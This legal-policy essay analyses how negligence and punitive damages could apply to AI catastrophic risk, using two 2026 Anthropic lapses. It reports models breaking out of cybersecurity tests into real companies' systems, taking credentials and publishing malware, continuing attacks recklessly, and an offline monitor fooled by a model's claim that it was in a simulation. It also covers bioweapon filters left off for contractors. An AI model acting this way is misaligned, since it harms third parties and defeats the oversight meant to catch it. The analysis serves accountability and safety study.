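The US Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids "grossly excessive" punitive damages. The best precedent for considering harm that never happened when applying this limit is the Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO had agreed to pay Alliance 22 percent of the revenue from oil and gas under a tract of land in West Virginia. TXO then paid $6,000 for a worthless deed and used it to dispute Alliance's title, hoping to renegotiate the royalties. Alliance's actual loss was $19,000, the cost of defending its title in court, but the jury added $10 million in punitive damages.

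The Supreme Court upheld the $10 million award, which was more than 500 times the actual damages. Justice Stevens's plurality opinion relied partly on the millions of dollars potentially at stake, along with TXO's bad faith, wealth and wider pattern of fraud. Alliance estimated that the wells would bring in $22.5 million to $37.5 million, so its royalties would have been roughly $5 million to $8 million. The award was therefore about 1.25 to 2 times the potential loss.

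The case helps Weil's proposal less than it might seem to, because TXO was deliberately trying to take the money and the potential victim was the plaintiff. An AI developer usually isn't trying to cause a catastrophe, and most of the potential victims wouldn't be parties to the lawsuit.

Ten years later, the court became stricter about ratios. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. It allowed for exceptions, such as when especially bad conduct causes only a small economic loss.

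In the example, the formula produces a ratio of 40 to 1. If a court limited it to 9 to 1, the plaintiff who lost $2 million would receive $18 million instead of $80 million. If the smaller harms rise and fall in proportion to the catastrophic risk, the developer would then pay $22.5 million for each 1 in 10,000 of added risk. It would still install the full filter, but it would skip the vetting, which would cost $130 million and reduce its damages by only $45 million. That would leave the risk at 16 in 10,000. The result is the same under the no-deployment and reasonable-care baselines, because the limit lowers the damages for each increment of risk as well as the total.

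The most serious obstacle is *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who aren't parties to the case. A jury had awarded the widow of Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker of Marlboros who died of lung cancer, about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The company relied on *State Farm* to challenge the size of the award, but according to the Supreme Court's opinion, Oregon's highest court had found that it was not grossly excessive. The Supreme Court based its decision on the harm to nonparties rather than the size of the award, and sent the case back to Oregon.

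Potential harm can still count, but only potential harm to the plaintiff, according to a summary on JD Supra. Most of N is potential harm to other people. If the $800 million a year in the example were divided evenly among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, each person's share would be less than $3. A plaintiff could argue for using the full value of their own life, without discounting it for the catastrophe's low probability. But that would stretch *TXO*, where the defendant was actively trying to cause the potential loss, to cover an event with a yearly chance of 0.2 percent.

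A plaintiff may be able to use danger to others as evidence of how reprehensible the developer's conduct was. This could support a larger award within the permitted range, but a jury couldn't calculate N and add it to the award. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer would expose itself to punitive damages under existing law if it released a dangerous model and argued in its defense that it couldn't have reduced the danger. Those damages would depend on the developer's disregard for a known risk, so they might have little to do with the $600 million or $800 million that the baselines produce.

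A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it couldn't override the constitutional limits. Civil penalties paid to the state might be a better way to charge for risk to the public, because one plaintiff wouldn't receive money for dangers to everyone else. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable and let attorneys general seek civil penalties, while keeping existing negligence claims. A legislature that wanted to base those penalties on added risk would have to specify a baseline.

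As of December 2026, no court appears to have ordered an AI developer to pay damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen. Ramakrishnan discusses injury suits up to mid-2026, including several over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

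## Two disclosed safety lapses measured against each baseline

Anthropic disclosed two safety lapses in 2026 that show how the baselines apply to real events. In one, its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, doing far less damage than a catastrophe would. In the other, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. That lapse has no known victims, but it could have contributed to a catastrophe. These comparisons can't show whether Anthropic was legally negligent, because much of the evidence a court would want isn't public.

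### What happened in the cybersecurity tests

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

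In each of Anthropic's tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for public releases, because the tests were meant to show what the models could do without them.

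In July, Anthropic considered the most serious incident to be the one in which Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and then entered a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it recognised the target was real. Two of the victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the other.

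### What "no deployment" means for a test

Anthropic was testing these models, not deploying them to customers, so the closest equivalent to the no-deployment baseline is a world without the test. Nobody would have broken into these organisations' systems in that world, so all the harm they suffered counts as added.

The test's effect on catastrophic risk depends on what Anthropic would have done with an untested model. Anthropic uses the test results to design safeguards, so if it would have released the model anyway, with worse safeguards, the test may have reduced the total risk despite the break-ins. If it would have kept the model off the market, the comparison also includes the risk from the release. An analyst who uses "no test" as the baseline therefore has to specify whether the model would still have been released.

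Suppose a test with an accidental internet connection adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, but its results lead to safeguards that lower the chance by 20 in 100,000. Compared with no test and the same release, the test reduces expected harm by $190 million a year. Compared with the same test properly isolated, it increases expected harm by $10 million a year. That $10 million is the expected harm from the lapse, and the benefit of testing doesn't offset it because an isolated test would have provided the same benefit.

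### What isolation would have changed

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is strong evidence that the failure to isolate them was a cause in fact, since isolation would have prevented the break-ins whatever the models' tendencies.

Isolation should also easily pass Hand's test. The evaluations were supposed to run offline, so they didn't need the internet connection, and the main burden was checking that it was closed. Anthropic acknowledges that running models without their usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

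The calculation is harder when testers want internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Isolating the tests from the internet would have made them less realistic, so a court would have to weigh the value of realism against the danger.

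Both Anthropic and Irregular could have checked for the accidental connection. If a check by either company would have found it, each company's failure to check was a cause in fact of the break-ins, even though the other also failed to check. But attributing the whole added risk to each company would count it twice.

### Other precautions and the evidence about them

A plaintiff could instead complain that Anthropic had switched off cybersecurity filters for the tests. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. But using them would have made it harder to measure what the models could do, so isolation was probably the better precaution.

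Whether a complaint about monitoring succeeds would depend on the kind of monitor. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behaviour. Its new offline monitors, which examine a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was only in a simulation. A plaintiff who complained only about the lack of such an offline monitor would therefore struggle to prove cause in fact for that incident.

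The prompts are another possibility, since they didn't specify which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic thought a clear limit would probably have kept its models off the internet. It later reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 continued its attack much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 behaved about the same when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

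These experiments come unusually close to making a comparison that courts usually have to imagine, such as whether an accident would have happened at a lower speed. Researchers can return a model to an earlier point, change one fact and see what it does. The evidence is still imperfect, because adding a clue halfway through a run isn't the same as giving the model a better prompt at the start.

The reruns also show why actual harm can be a poor guide to expected harm. The internal research model stopped its attack in the real incident but continued in most reruns. Its victim may have been lucky, and a charge based only on what happened would understate the risk.

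Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Better alignment training is therefore another possible precaution, but it is hard to use as a baseline because Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause of the biased reasoning.

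### Whether similar incidents elsewhere lower the figure

If other developers' tests reached the internet as often as Anthropic's did, Anthropic's added risk would be close to zero compared with industry practice. But industry practice could mean either what developers intended or what they achieved. Anthropic kept most of its cybersecurity tests offline, and OpenAI's test environment was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic fell short if the baseline is the isolation developers intended, but may have been typical if that isolation often failed and the baseline includes those failures.

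The incidents also had different causes. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. A simple check of the connections would have helped Anthropic but probably not OpenAI, so counting both incidents as the same practice would obscure the importance of that check. Even if many developers had failed to make it, a US court could still find the omission negligent, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

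| Baseline | What stays the same | Evidence needed | What is public | Direction of the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | The model and the plan to release it | How the test results changed the safeguards | Anthropic uses the results to design safeguards | Above zero for the break-ins, possibly below zero for catastrophic risk |
| Same test, isolated | The model, the prompt and the disabled filters | When a check would have found the connection | Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented the incidents | Above zero, by all the expected harm from the open connection |
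| Same test, clearer prompt | The open connection and the disabled filters | Many complete runs with the new prompt | Partial reruns with mixed results | Probably above zero, but less than for isolation |
| Industry practice | Everyone else's tests | How often other developers' tests reached the internet, and why | Incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google | Near zero if Anthropic was typical, above zero if most developers isolated their tests successfully |

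Isolation would have prevented the break-ins and reduced the chance of a more dangerous model causing a catastrophe through the same connection. Weil's formula for punitive damages requires this kind of link between small and large harms. But nobody can calculate the risk of catastrophe from the published figures.

Seven of the 141,006 runs led to the four incidents. Estimating the chance of a break-in when a test has an open connection means dividing seven by the number of runs that had one, which may be much smaller than the total. Simulations suggest a far higher rate in some situations. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models misbehaved in roughly 30 percent. These exercises were designed to provoke the behaviour, so their rates can't be used as that estimate either.

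A court would also want to know whether anyone had noticed a warning sign. In August, Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual activity before July 23, including unexpected network traffic. In a follow-up letter, Casar writes that the company's response did not address the question. An ignored warning would mean the danger was easier to foresee, which would strengthen the case for negligence.

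### Eleven months without biological weapons filters

Anthropic disclosed the other lapse on August 14 in its *Risk Report* (2026). The company pays outside vendors whose workers chat with its models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on these conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the report's figures of about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the classifiers and the logging of conversations they would have flagged.

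The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these workers. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer (a person who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave).

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' side of the conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

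### Choosing the missing precaution

Running the classifiers was the obvious precaution, and correcting a setting takes very little effort. Reasonable care might still have meant filtering ordinary contractors' conversations while exempting a small, well-vetted group, because red-teamers sometimes have to find out what a model would do without its filters.

The added risk depends on the details of that exemption. If the baseline exempts the same poorly vetted red-teamers, an attacker hired as one faces no filter in either world, so that part of the risk cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the baseline also includes better vetting.

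Logging, a separate precaution, might have led a reviewer to notice the flagged conversations and discover the gap earlier, though it would not have blocked a dangerous answer. Assuming contractors used the models at a steady rate, discovering the gap after one month would have prevented about ten elevenths of the exposure.

A baseline without any contractor access raises the same problem as a baseline without cybersecurity tests. Contractors' feedback may help make later models safer, so the analyst would have to predict how Anthropic would have trained them without that feedback. The analyst would also have to consider that a malicious contractor could instead have used the filtered public version of Claude or an unfiltered open-weight model. Only the help that an unfiltered Claude gives beyond these alternatives counts as added risk.

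| Baseline | What stays the same | Evidence needed | What is public | Direction of the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contractor access | Public releases and rivals' models | What attackers would have used instead, and how feedback affects safety | The numbers of people and exchanges | Probably above zero, but below zero if feedback prevents more harm |
| Classifiers for ordinary contractors | The contractors, their tasks and red-teamers' exemptions | How much dangerous help the classifiers would have blocked | The results of the transcript review | Above zero, probably small |
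| Logging without blocking | The contractors and their unfiltered access | When a reviewer would have noticed the problem | One setting disabled both blocking and logging | Above zero if logging would have ended the gap sooner |
| Industry practice | The contractors and rivals' models | Whether rivals filter their own contractors' traffic | No comparable disclosure from a rival, according to The Next Web | Unknown, and zero if rivals had an equivalent gap |

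### What the absence of misuse can show

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that sustained help is more dangerous than a single conversation, but he thinks one conversation could still matter a great deal to an attacker stuck on a particular step.

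The review is good evidence about what happened, but weaker evidence about how risky the gap was beforehand. If the search could catch every attempt at misuse, finding none among 50,000 people puts the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of misuse at about 6 people in 100,000. If it could catch only half, the limit is about 12 in 100,000. Either rate could matter, since one capable attacker might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

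In a separate incident disclosed in the same report, a few workers at data-labelling vendors obtained an access key they weren't supposed to have and used models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological weapons classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic found no sign that they wanted to make weapons, but the incident shows that a vendor's approval didn't guarantee that a worker would follow the rules.

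An analyst could try to estimate the gap's added risk by multiplying the number of people with access by three probabilities: that a person would seek help with an attack, that the missing filter would give them decisive help they couldn't get elsewhere, and that this help would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose these are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. If 50,000 people had access and a catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss, the added expected harm over the eleven months would be $50 million. But if each probability could be three times too high or too low, the figure could be anywhere from about $1.9 million to $1.35 billion. These numbers are invented, and no public evidence narrows the range much.

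Even a precise estimate would not ordinarily support a negligence claim, because nobody has an injury to sue over. Weil's proposal wouldn't change this, since it also requires an injured plaintiff. Tort law is therefore more likely to apply to the break-ins, although the missing filters were closer to the kind of catastrophe that Weil wants developers to pay for. A regulator could still penalise the missing filters if a statute allowed it to act on risk alone.

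### Anthropic's revised risk ratings

In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August, it changed that rating to low. Anthropic had originally examined how people might defeat its classifiers with jailbreaks, but it had not considered the contractors' platforms, which had no classifiers.

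The change from the original assessment to the revised one is a rough public estimate of the risk added by leaving the contractors' traffic unfiltered. Both assessments cover the same models and month, but the original assumed that the safeguards covered everyone who mattered, while the revised one accounts for the gap.

Nobody can do this subtraction with the published ratings, because they are words. Mowshowitz notes that no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low". The revision may also account for more than this one gap, since Anthropic says that finding it makes other unknown gaps more likely. Running the classifiers would have removed the risk from this gap but not from any others.

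Raising the February rating is consistent with saying that the gap very probably did no harm, because the two judgments use different information. By August, Anthropic had searched the transcripts and found no clear misuse. In February, nobody had searched them, and any of the contractors might have been an attacker. Under negligence law, a court would take the February perspective and ask whether Anthropic should have discovered the gap by then.

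The August report also raised the current rating for misalignment from very low to low because of the cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. This increase doesn't measure the effect of the open internet connection. Closing the connection would prevent similar break-ins, but it wouldn't resolve the doubts that the break-ins raised about how the models behave.

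The August ratings for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons were also low, so all four ratings were the same. However, a rating can stay the same while the evidence behind it changes considerably. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a cybersecurity blog, notes that Anthropic was less confident than before about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

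The numbers Anthropic does give for novel weapons cover a wide range. By Mowshowitz's account, it puts the chance that a given group attempts to develop an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. With ten such groups, the combined chance would be between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. The upper figure is 400 times the lower one, and Mowshowitz considers several of the probabilities too low. The effect of a temporary gap in the filters could easily be too small to detect against that range, so an analyst would do better to estimate the change directly than to subtract one estimate of total risk from another.

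In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) cautiously agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their review was lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. If they are right, leaving out a safeguard against misalignment may add little catastrophic risk today but could add much more once the models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
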